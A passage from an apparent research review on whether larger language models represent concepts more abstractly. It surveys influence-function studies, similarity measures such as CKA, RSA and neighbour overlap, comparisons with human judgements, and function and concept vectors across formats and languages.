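### Facts, procedures and whole datasets

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used far more queries. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same web text, about 160 billion tokens, and tested them on 5,415 facts, such as which country a college is in. Their method, TrackStar, compresses every gradient to about 65,000 numbers and rescales it to a standard length. This reduced the computation enough for them to search the whole training set rather than a sample.

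The TrackStar study distinguished documents that state a fact from documents that change the model's prediction of it. To measure the change, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a document and checked how much more likely the right answer became. BM25, a standard keyword search that does not use the model, was better than TrackStar at finding documents that state the fact, but the documents TrackStar found had more effect on the prediction. Many of them did not contain the fact and only strengthened general expectations, such as which names are common.

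Chang and colleagues report that, as parameters and training tokens increased, the documents that most influenced a model's answer overlapped more with those that stated the relevant fact. Larger models thus seem to rely more on texts that contain the fact and less on general associations. This partly supports the abstraction view, but a document that states where a college is will usually also name the college and the country, so the overlap could reflect shared wording. Meaning and wording go together closely enough in this test that a keyword search succeeded in finding documents that stated the fact.

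Reasoning problems are a better test of abstraction, because a worked solution can help with a problem that has different numbers and a different answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2025) applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They concluded that the models' reasoning relies on procedural knowledge from pretraining, which is knowledge of how to carry out a kind of task rather than of a particular answer. For factual questions, they found a document supporting the fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases, according to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026). Reliance on procedures is a form of abstraction, but two model sizes are too few to establish how it changes with scale. It also fits the training-data view, since the documents have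 to demonstrate the procedures.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, found that a change of training data mostly affects small and large models similarly. We might expect the effects to differ if the models learned from text in very different ways. The researchers trained models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets, including Wikipedia and several automatic selections of text, and measured the loss on six test sets. The datasets that worked well for a 57-million-parameter model generally also worked well for a 760-million-parameter one, although training the larger model took 175 times as much compute. The agreement was weaker on two question-answering tests, especially for the smallest models.

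This need not conflict with the results of Grosse and colleagues, because it concerns whole datasets. A dataset full of satire could help a small model predict a spoof by supplying the right names, and a large model by supplying examples of parody. The largest model here is also smaller than the smallest of the four in the earlier study, so a shift from words to themes could occur entirely above the sizes tested here.

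The study comes closer to a direct test with image classifiers. Khaddaj and colleagues compared the individual training images with the largest estimated effect on a prediction, and found a large overlap between small and large models. But the estimates were weak. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their correlation with the behaviour of retrained models was at most 0.21. The result is a reason to doubt that influence always changes with model size, but it doesn't test whether larger language models rely more on meaning and less on wording.

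### Whether the scores find the right documents

All the comparisons based on influence scores assume that the scores identify documents that actually affected the model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested this in a case where the cause was known. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones. The model then complied with 90 per cent of harmful test requests, compared with under 1 per cent after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, so the 20 harmful examples had clearly caused the change.

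Three kinds of influence score put a harmful training example first in only 0.1, 0.3 and 7.3 per cent of cases, while picking an example at random would have done so in 8 per cent. Comparing the model's activations on the test request with those on each training example did so in 98 per cent. The influence scores did much better when half the examples were harmful. On a set of arithmetic problems, they matched at least 94 per cent of the problems to an example of the same type.

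Li and colleagues attribute the failures to errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the definition of influence itself, because parameters can change without changing behaviour. They did not test EK-FAC, and fine-tuning on 250 examples differs greatly from training on billions of tokens. However, LiSSA also failed, and Grosse and colleagues had found it about as accurate as EK-FAC, so their validation offers only limited reassurance about EK-FAC.

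Sindlinger and colleagues ran a controlled test on models trained from scratch. They trained one model on the full data and, for each of four features of English grammar, a second model on the data without the sentences that showed the feature. One feature was the choice of reflexive pronoun, as in "the boy hurt himself" rather than "herself". They kept the queries on which the full model preferred the correct sentence and the second model did not, since the removed sentences had presumably taught the full model to answer these. Then they scored a sample of five million training sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one, and ranked them. If the score works well, the removed sentences should rank near the top.

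In the largest model, the best method was K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the final correction. For phrases such as "there are few cars", 86 per cent of its top ten sentences had the right feature. The share was about 50 per cent for two other features but only 30 per cent for reflexives, for which the keyword search BM25 reached 100 per cent. A similar test used facts about pairs of names, such as Paris and France. In a model trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19 per cent mentioned both.

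A sentence without the feature may still have helped the model learn it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" also teaches a model to match a pronoun to a boy. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Dai and colleagues (2026) that tested such indirect evidence for 15 features of grammar. Removing the most influential sentences that did not show a feature lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. The scores had therefore identified helpful sentences that a simple count of sentences with the feature would have recorded as misses.

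The experiment also allows a numerical check of whether influence becomes more abstract with scale. A top-ranked sentence that showed the right feature could use the same word or construction as the query, or a different one of the same kind, such as "ever" for a query with "at all". If influence became more abstract, the second type should become more common. The table gives the percentage of sentences showing the feature that were of the second type. The first three columns are for models with 125 million parameters, and the last is for a model with 356 million.

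| Feature | 68 million tokens | 130 million tokens | 1.3 billion tokens | 5.6 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few…" | 8.1 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 11.3 |
| Reflexive pronouns | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Words such as "ever" and "anymore" | 24.0 | 23.6 | 14.7 | 17.4 |
| Questions such as "Which girls ran?" | 6.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The share was highest in the largest model for the first two features, but for the other two it was lower there than in the smallest run. For reflexives, as the training data grew, fewer of the top ten sentences contained a reflexive and more gave indirect evidence. This looks like growing abstraction, but the starting result, at 68 million tokens, is doubtful. In that run, 276 reflexive queries met the condition that only the full model was right, while only the second model was right on 312 others. Many of the 276 correct answers were therefore probably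 luck rather than something the model had learned from the removed sentences.

The larger models in this experiment were also trained on more tokens, and each model was trained only once. Even the largest has fewer than half the parameters of the smallest model in the study by Grosse and colleagues, and in that model the top-ranked passages mostly shared words with the query. Both the abstraction view and the surface-form view would therefore predict that models this small depend strongly on particular words. Separating the two views would require repeating the removal experiment with models of several billion parameters.

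## Whether models' representations become more alike, and more human, with size

If larger models approach a single best way of representing the world, as Huh and colleagues expect, they should resemble one another more than small models do. Researchers test this by giving two models the same inputs and comparing which inputs lie close together in each model's activation space and which lie far apart. They cannot compare the activation vectors number by number, because the two models' vectors may have different lengths, and even models of the same design may use different directions for the same concept.

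### Three ways to compare two models

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two models by measuring the distance between every pair of inputs in each model. It usually ranks the distances within each model and correlates the two sets of ranks. The score is 1 if both models put the distances in the same order, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products instead of distances. It subtracts the average activation vector from every vector and then makes a table K for each model, containing the dot product of every pair of inputs, including each input with itself. The score is

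CKA = (K_A · K_B) / (|K_A| |K_B|)

where K_A · K_B multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products, and |K| is the square root of K · K. Unlike RSA on ranks, CKA can change when the distances change but keep their order.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses much less information. For each input, it finds the k nearest other inputs in each model and calculates the share that the two models have in common. The score is the average share over all inputs.

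Suppose that two toy models each represent four words with a single number:

| Word | Position in model A | Nearest word in A | Position in model B | Nearest word in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | dog | 0 | dog |
| dog | 1 | cat | 3 | car |
| car | 5 | lorry | 5 | dog |
| lorry | 7 | car | 9 | car |

Only "cat" and "lorry" have the same nearest neighbour in both models, so with k = 1 the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. For the same numbers, RSA gives 0.83 and CKA gives 0.91. The large distances, such as the one between "cat" and "lorry", are similar in both models, but "dog" is closer to "cat" in one and to "car" in the other. How similar two models look therefore depends a good deal on the measure.

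### Vision and language models

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. They grouped the models by how many tasks each solved in a standard benchmark, and measured the average neighbour overlap within each group. The most capable models were the most alike, while the weaker ones differed from one another in many ways.

Two vision models may be alike because they learned from similar photographs, so a stricter test compares models that learned from different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. If the two kinds of model represent things alike, and a picture of a lighthouse lies near a picture of a harbour in the vision model, then the two captions should lie near each other in the language model. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely it matched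 the vision models in which items lay near each other, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP models, which learn from pictures and text together, matched the language models best.

This experiment related similarity to predictive performance rather than parameter count, so it cannot show whether size or training data made the representations more alike.

### Agreement by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that similarity scores can rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. This is easiest to see for CKA with random numbers. Suppose that two models respond to n inputs with unrelated random vectors of d numbers, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. In both tables of dot products, the n entries on the diagonal, where an input meets itself, are about d. The other entries, roughly n² of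 them, are positive or negative at random, and their squares average d. When CKA multiplies the two tables, the random entries cancel, but the diagonal entries add up to nd². Dividing by the lengths of the tables gives

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (d + n)

When d is much smaller than n, this chance score is about d/n, which matches the order of magnitude that Gröger and colleagues derive. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures and captions in their experiment. With that many inputs, two unrelated random models would score about 0.5 if they were 1,024 dimensions wide and 0.89 if they were 8,192 wide. Real activations vary mainly along a limited number of directions, so their chance scores are lower, but they can still rise with width. RSA doesn't have this problem for a single pair of layers, because it leaves out the diagonal and its average over random pairings is zero.

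Neighbour overlap also has a chance score above zero, but this score does not depend on width. Each input has n − 1 possible neighbours, so k neighbours chosen at random will include, on average, a share k/(n − 1) of the k neighbours in the other model. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, that is 0.0098. In the toy example it is 1/3, which is not far below the overlap of 0.5.

Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. The highest of many chance scores will usually be well above their average. Gröger and colleagues show that, with M pairs of layers, the excess grows at most as σ√(ln M), where σ is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Two 24-layer models have 576 pairs between them, for which √(ln M) is 2.52. Two 80-layer models have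 6,400 pairs, for which it is 2.96, only 17 per cent higher. The real increase is probably smaller, because neighbouring layers resemble each other. Width is likely to be the more serious problem, especially since deeper models are usually wider too.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues measure the chance agreement directly. They shuffle the items of one model so that, for example, each picture goes with a random caption. This removes any real correspondence but leaves the width and depth of the models as they were. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, record the highest score over all pairs of layers, and repeat this with new shuffles, 200 times in their simulations. The threshold c is the score that about 5 per cent of the shuffles exceed. If the original score is s, the corrected score is

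(s − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if s is below c. Suppose that a small model has an original score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25, while a large one has a score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50. Both have a corrected score of 0.20, so the apparent gain from size disappears.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which rotates one model's arrangement to fit the other's as closely as possible, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that capable models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but find little evidence that their whole arrangements converge. The trend in CKA did, however, remain positive after the correction.

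### Shared neighbours and shared distances

The measures that lost their trend differ from neighbour overlap in two ways. They cover the whole arrangement of items rather than small neighbourhoods, and they depend on the distances between items rather than only on which items are close. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) investigates which of these differences matters.

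They needed a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores the lengths of distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. A tree for n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common. In the toy example, both trees link "cat" to "dog", "dog" to "car" and "car" to "lorry", so the tree overlap is 1, although the neighbour overlap is only 0.5.

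You and colleagues used the same number of vision–language pairs, with a similar correction for chance. Both neighbour overlap and tree overlap generally rose with the capacity of the models, and the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.968. They then made both measures sensitive to distance by giving each shared link a weight of

exp(−|ln(D_A/D_B)| / τ)

where D_A and D_B are its lengths in the two models, after scaling, and a smaller τ demands closer agreement. With τ = 1, the weighted scores were 86 per cent of the original for neighbours and 83 per cent for trees. With τ = 0.1 they were 39 and 35 per cent, and with τ = 0.01 about 6 per cent for both. The last setting is very strict, since a difference of 1 per cent between two distances already reduces the weight to 0.37, so low scores there are not surprising. More importantly, the rise with capacity also flattened as τ became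 smaller. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but converge much less on exact distances.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the global part of this conclusion in *From Plato to Aristotle*. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the vision–language pairs they examined, these links made up about 88 per cent of those that two trees shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap with k = 1, which would also explain why You and colleagues found such a high correlation. The trees shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this number rises with model size.

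They also argue that the correction for chance can remove a real trend in CKA. The pair of layers with the highest chance score sets the threshold, even if a different pair matches best. Suppose the best-matching layers score 0.60 and would score 0.10 by chance, but another pair would score 0.50 by chance. The threshold is then about 0.50, so the corrected score is 0.20. With a threshold of 0.10, it would be 0.56. The table gives the rank correlation between CKA and language model size in four families, averaged over the vision models.

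| Language models | Parameters | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted in Pythia, which covers the widest range of sizes. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a reliable correlation. When Shi and colleagues chose either the middle or the last layer in advance, the correction did not reverse the trend in any family. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

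Another of their results casts some doubt on neighbour overlap as well. Huh and colleagues had cut off extreme activation values before comparing models. Without this step, the correlation between size and neighbour overlap in the middle layers of BLOOMZ fell from 0.84 to −0.92, and the correlation between size and CKA fell from 0.70 to −1.00. This is only one model family, but a trend that reverses with a routine preprocessing choice is weak evidence about the effect of size.

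Agreement between vision and language models also looks smaller on larger sets of items. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that, when only each item's nearest neighbour is compared (k = 1), overlap between the two kinds of model fell by a factor of 50 as the set grew, while overlap between models of the same kind fell by a factor of two at most. A larger set is a harder test because each item has closer neighbours. The nearest neighbour of a lighthouse may be any view of the coast in a set of a few hundred pictures, but in a set of a million it is probably another lighthouse, and both models have to place the same one nearest.

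With k = 10, Shi and colleagues found that the median overlap between vision and language models' nearest neighbours was 0.091 for 256 pictures and 0.0085 for 16,384. Chance would give about 0.039 and 0.0006, so although the overlap was smaller with more pictures, it increased from about twice the chance score to about 14 times. The models clearly share some structure, but it is coarse, since even with 256 pictures they agreed on fewer than one in ten neighbours.

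### Language models compared with each other

All these scaling tests compare vision models with language models, so they are only indirect evidence about language models alone. A language model could learn a more general concept of justice or negation without becoming more like a model trained on photographs. Two language models could also become more alike in ways that no vision model shares.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, compared 67 open language models on a reverse dictionary task, in which a model reads a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and has to supply the word. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the activations that the models produced for the descriptions. Models that supplied the right word more than 70 per cent of the time had similar arrangements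 of concepts, while models below 50 per cent differed more from one another.

More complex models also tended to have representations closer to those of Llama 3 70B, the main model in the study. This is what the abstraction view predicts, but the measure of complexity combined size with the amount of training data. Qwen2-0.5B was an exception. It counted as relatively complex despite having only half a billion parameters, presumably because it was trained on so much data, yet its representations were unlike those of Llama 3 70B. This might mean that a lot of data cannot make up for a small network, though Xu and colleagues suggest that data quality could also be responsible.

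Language models agree much less about the distances between similar sentences than about distances overall. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 checkpoints (saved versions) of models ranging from GPT-2 to more recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They modified RSA so that it could count only pairs of sentences that are close neighbours in at least one of the two models. Over all pairs of sentences from the web, the average score was about 0.53. It fell to about 0.31 when each sentence's neighbourhood contained 20 per cent of the other sentences, and to near 0.10 when it contained only 0.5 per cent. The toy models above likewise agree about the large distances but not about the nearest words. Part of the drop may be statistical, because the distances between nearby sentences are almost equal, so a slight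 difference between two models can easily change their order.

Wu and Khosla measured how much models agree, but did not test whether agreement grows with size. Their results are therefore compatible with the finding of Gröger and colleagues that models converge mainly in their local neighbourhoods, because local agreement could be low at every size and still rise as models grow.

### Why similar models need not be robust

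Even perfect similarity between two models' representations would not show that their concepts are robust. An exact copy of a model has a similarity of 1 to the original, however fragile both are. Llama 3.1 8B separates true statements from false ones less well when they contain typos, and so would its copy. Models trained on the same web text may also share weaknesses. Most similarity scores come from clean inputs, which do not test robustness.

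Wu and Khosla tested what the agreement between language models depends on by giving one model the original sentences and the other an altered version of each. Paraphrasing the sentences reduced RSA only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44. Scrambling the words reduced it to 0.22, so the agreement depends on more than which words a sentence contains. Changing the negation, for example from "nobody is riding the bicycle" to "a person is riding the bicycle", reduced it from 0.43 to 0.18.

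However, the RSA score hardly changed when one model was given a sentence saying that the president advised the doctor and the other was given the same sentence with the roles swapped. The models' similarity on such sentences seems to come largely from the words the sentences share, so two models could score well even if neither clearly represented who advised whom. The score was still 0.31 when both models were given lists of invented words, which have no meaning.

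Testing whether larger models are more robust would require giving models of different sizes the same altered inputs and measuring how far each model's own representations move. If paraphrases move them less in larger models and a change of roles moves them more, that would be much better evidence for the abstraction view than finding that larger models are more similar to each other.

### Resemblance to people

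Models could become more alike without becoming more like people, so resemblance to people needs separate tests. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022), an early large study, compared vision models with people who had seen three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. For each model, the study found the two pictures with the most similar activations and counted the third as the model's choice. Guessing would match people's choices a third of the time. Because people disagree with each other, even a perfect model could match only about 67 per cent.

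The vision models' size and architecture had almost no effect on how often they matched people. The training objective and training data mattered much more. Models trained on images with text, or on larger and more varied image collections, matched people more often. This supports the training-data view, but only for vision models of that period.

Xu and colleagues used judgements of the same kind to test Llama 3 70B, which was trained without images. Its representations matched people's choices 52.4 per cent of the time, a little over half of the way from chance to the ceiling of 67.7 per cent. FastText, an older system that assigns one vector to each word, reached 43.5 per cent, or about 30 per cent of the way. Llama did worst when people seemed to have chosen by colour or texture, which may be hard to learn from text alone. But on 48 of 52 scales, such as the speed of animals, its representations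 predicted human ratings with a correlation above 0.5. These comparisons focus on one large model, so they do not show whether resemblance to people increases with size.

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) compared how 20 people and five language models rated 766 Mandarin words on ten dimensions, including space, time, emotion and animacy. The models, from smallest to largest by the researchers' estimates, were GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Models ranked as larger gave ratings more like people's on eight of the ten dimensions. The trend was not statistically significant for emotion (p = 0.083) or animacy (p = 0.211).

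OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models, and Hong and colleagues treat the ranking as a rough indicator of capability rather than parameter count. The statistical test used 100 comparisons between a model and a person, but only five models. A trend across five models could easily reflect better training data or newer training methods. The study compared the models' answers rather than their activations, so it is at best indirect evidence about how the models represent the words.

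*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026), a study with more models, found that the effect of size depends on the task. In one task, 21 language models freely listed properties, situations or associations for abstract words. For "art", a person might mention a painting or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into categories such as sensory experience, emotion and social life. They then calculated how closely each category's share of a model's answers followed its share of people's answers from word to word.

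In one experiment with 293 words, the best model reached an average correlation of 0.38 with people, while the estimated ceiling, the correlation between two groups of people, was 0.97. In another with 235 abstract words, the best result was 0.37 and the ceiling was 0.92. Larger models were not reliably closer to people. The models produced more word associations than people did and referred less to emotions and other inner states. The ceiling is high because averaging over a group removes individual differences, and a single person would probably fall short of it too. But the models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people, so they may have converged on something that reflects their similar training rather than how people think about these words.

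The results were quite different when the same 21 models rated 751 nouns on 14 given scales, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model reached a correlation of 0.76 with people, against a human ceiling of 0.87. On the 93 words in both tasks, models reached 78 per cent of the human ceiling for ratings but only 32 per cent for free descriptions. Larger models did better at the ratings, which fits the trend that Hong and colleagues found, since their study also used ratings.

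Chlapanis and colleagues then looked for the missing information in the activations of two Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate features. For most of the scales, they found a feature whose strength correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings. When they strengthened the feature for social content in the smaller model, the model listed more social properties. So at least some of the information is present in the activations, but it has too little influence on what the model writes when it describes a word freely.

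Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, may be part of the reason. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models without it were moderately closer to people. However, those models needed examples in the prompt to do the task, and the examples could have changed their answers.

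## Whether a concept keeps one representation across formats and languages

A single model may represent the same concept differently across formats and languages, and comparisons between models do not show whether it does. The idea of opposites, for example, can appear in a list of word pairs, a multiple-choice question or a French exercise. To test this, researchers express each concept in several forms and check whether the activations group by concept or by form. They can also take a vector from one form and check whether it has the same effect in another.

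An early version of this test mainly measured behaviour. An, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, trained Google's T5 and OpenAI's GPT-2 to translate sentences into a formal notation, then fine-tuned them on a second task with the same grammar but different words. T5 got 19 per cent of the test sentences right when trained only on the second task, and 72 per cent when trained on the first task beforehand. GPT-2's score rose from 8 to 48 per cent. The gain disappeared when the first task kept its words but had a different grammar, so the models had carried over the grammar. Larger versions of both models gained more. Copies that started from random parameters gained only about two points, even though they learned the first task almost perfectly, so the transfer also depended on earlier training on ordinary text.

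### Function vectors and concept vectors

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, looked for general representations inside four models: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion). They examined the attention heads, the components that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. They tested seven relations between words: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, present to past tense, and singular to plural. Each prompt gave a few worked examples of a relation, then a new word for the model to apply it to. The prompts came in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English.

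To find the attention heads that contribute most to the answer, the researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. They started with prompts whose examples were mismatched, such as "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?", so nothing showed that the task was to find antonyms. For each head, they inserted its average output from correct antonym prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer, "Dirty", became. They then added together these average outputs for the heads with the largest effects to get a function vector.

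They also looked for attention heads that track the concept, whatever their effect on the answer. They scored each head using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which measured how closely the similarities between the head's outputs for different prompts matched a table with a 1 for pairs of prompts with the same concept and a 0 for all other pairs. Adding up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a concept vector.

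The methods for finding function vectors and concept vectors selected different attention heads, with no overlap between their top five in any model. In Llama 70B, function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. Concept vectors grouped by concept across all three formats, though they kept some trace of the format. This grouping is partly a result of the selection method, because the researchers chose heads whose outputs grouped by concept.

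Steering is a fairer test because it used separate prompts, which mixed examples pairing English words with their antonyms and examples pairing them with their French translations. Without steering, the models tended to translate. The table shows which token's probability rose most, and by how many percentage points, when the researchers added an antonym vector in Llama 70B and asked about "salty".

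| Vector taken from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", 56 | "sweet", 49 |
| Open questions in French | "su", the start of "sucré", 31 | "sweet", 54 |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket, 53 | "sweet", 35 |

When the prompts were in Spanish, a concept vector from English questions steered Llama 70B towards the Spanish antonym, so the vector seems to represent antonyms in general rather than English ones. This is a single example, but concept vectors also had the more consistent effects in all four models.

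However, concept vectors have little effect unless the prompt already contains the concept. When the researchers patched activations from one format into another in Llama 70B, they again found heads from the function vectors and none from the concept vectors. The models have a fairly general representation of these relations, consistent with the abstraction view, but they seem to produce their answers mostly with format-specific components, which fits the surface-form view.

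### What ten times as many parameters changed

All four models had both kinds of vector, so a model with seven or eight billion parameters can form concept vectors, and one with about 70 billion still relies on format-specific function vectors.

The two sets of heads overlap less in the larger models, but some decrease is expected by chance because larger models have more heads. In a model with N heads, two random lists of 100 share 100²/N heads on average.

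| Model | Attention heads | Shared among the top 100 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 13 | 2.0 |

Relative to chance, the overlap is about the same in both Llama models and higher in the larger Qwen model than in the smaller one. These results are not evidence that general and format-specific components separate as models grow.

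Function vectors from French questions made French answers much more likely in the two larger models but had almost no such effect in the smaller ones. This difference goes against the abstraction view because it suggests that the larger models' function vectors carry more information about the format. However, the best settings used five heads in both larger models, compared with one in the smaller Llama and three in the smaller Qwen, so the steering may simply have been stronger in the larger models.

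The same team's earlier study, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), included two more abstract concepts, "previous" and "next". It tested them with familiar lists, such as the days of the week, and with rows of symbols in which the model had to name the item before or after a marker. Even in Llama 70B, no head represented either concept in the same way across these tasks. The best score was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for concepts such as antonym. Yet the model answered 98 per cent of the questions on familiar lists correctly, and 62 per cent of those on rows of symbols.

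The surface-form view predicts this pattern, and it also predicts where the model failed. In puzzles that asked for the next letter, the model scored 35 per cent with the normal alphabet, 10 per cent with a slightly shuffled one and zero after heavier shuffling. However, the method can only find linear representations, so the model could have a common nonlinear representation of "next".

### Prose, code and mathematical notation

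Natural languages have far more in common with each other than with code. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) wrote 18 reasoning concepts, such as set intersection and causal chains, in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps. They used three examples of each concept in each form, for a total of 324 texts. They measured how closely the similarities between activations matched shared concepts and how closely they matched shared forms. They also trained a probe to identify the concept in one form and tested it on the others, where chance accuracy was 5.6 per cent.

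| Model | Parameters | Concept score | Form score | Probe accuracy on other forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 0.100 | 0.430 | 32.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.126 | 0.501 | 52.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.150 | 0.485 | 59.8% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 0.200 | 0.529 | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.165 | 0.525 | 53.9% |

The concept score doubles from the smallest model to the best one, while the form score rises by about a quarter, which gives some support to the abstraction view. However, the form score is higher than the concept score in every model, as supporters of the surface-form view can point out. There is also some support for the training-data view, because the best model isn't the largest. Mistral did better than the slightly larger Llama, which Yuan and Su attribute to Mistral's training data. Between the two Qwen models, the only pair from the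 same family, the concept score rose from 0.126 to 0.150.

The scores make form look more dominant than it is, because the maximum possible score is lower for concepts than for forms. Each score is a rank correlation with a yes-or-no table of which pairs match, so it cannot reach 1. If a share q of the pairs match, the maximum is √(3q(1 − q)). About 5 per cent of the pairs share a concept and 16 per cent share a form, so the maximum is 0.39 for concepts and 0.64 for forms. Mistral's concept score is about half of its maximum and its form score about four fifths. GPT-2 XL's concept score is about a quarter of its maximum and its form score about two thirds.

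Yuan and Su then looked for the part of the activation space that represents the concepts. They averaged the activations for each concept over all its forms and kept the ten directions along which these averages differed most. Within these ten dimensions, the concept score was 0.317 for GPT-2 XL and between 0.357 and 0.368 for the other four models, which is close to the maximum. The form score fell to between 0.008 and 0.118. High concept scores are expected because the directions were chosen using the concept labels, but concepts left out of the fitting also scored well above chance. The models with three billion or more parameters hardly differ in this measure. Most of the difference between them in the first table may therefore come from how much other information their activations contain.

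Removing these ten dimensions changed the predictions of all five models less than removing five dimensions that carried the form of the text did. As with the concept vectors, the most general part of the representation did not have the most effect on behaviour.

Size made no visible difference to the gap between prose and code. When Yuan and Su replaced the activation for a mathematical text with that for its English version, the models kept 65 to 73 per cent of their ten most likely next tokens, compared with 16 to 22 per cent for code. The smaller GPT-2 XL kept slightly more than Llama 8B in both cases. Yuan and Su think that prose and mathematics both describe reasoning, while code gives instructions for carrying it out.

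### Hierarchies of concepts

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) includes larger models and tests a different kind of structure. It treats an attribute such as "can fly" as a direction in activation space with a threshold. A concept is then the region where all its attributes are above their thresholds. The region for "eagle" should lie inside the region for "bird", because eagles have all the attributes of birds and some of their own. Such nested and overlapping regions form a lattice.

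Xiong tested this on words for animals, plants, food, events and cognition from WordNet, a dictionary database that records which concepts fall under which others. In three models with seven or eight billion parameters, the attributes were easier to read off for the physical categories (F1 scores of 78 to 83 per cent) than for the abstract ones (70 to 75 per cent). F1 is an accuracy measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Across Llama 3 models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, performance improved modestly for animals, plants and food and much more for events and cognition.

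This supports a limited version of the abstraction view, in which size matters most for concepts without obvious physical attributes. However, the smaller models already did well on the physical categories, which left less room for improvement there. GPT-4o produced the attribute labels, so part of the gain could reflect a closer match between larger models and another large model. The study also provides little evidence about surface form, because Xiong averaged the activations over synonyms, which removes much of the variation in wording.

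### Features shared between languages

The best-known evidence that larger models share more representations between languages comes from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They trained a second network to reproduce what part of each layer computes, using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. To find out what a feature stands for, they looked at the texts that activate it.

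When a language model was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages. Researchers then replaced the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in the language of the question each time, though the new features had to be about six times as strong as normal. However, the shared features for largeness were often more strongly connected to English output words than to French or Chinese ones.

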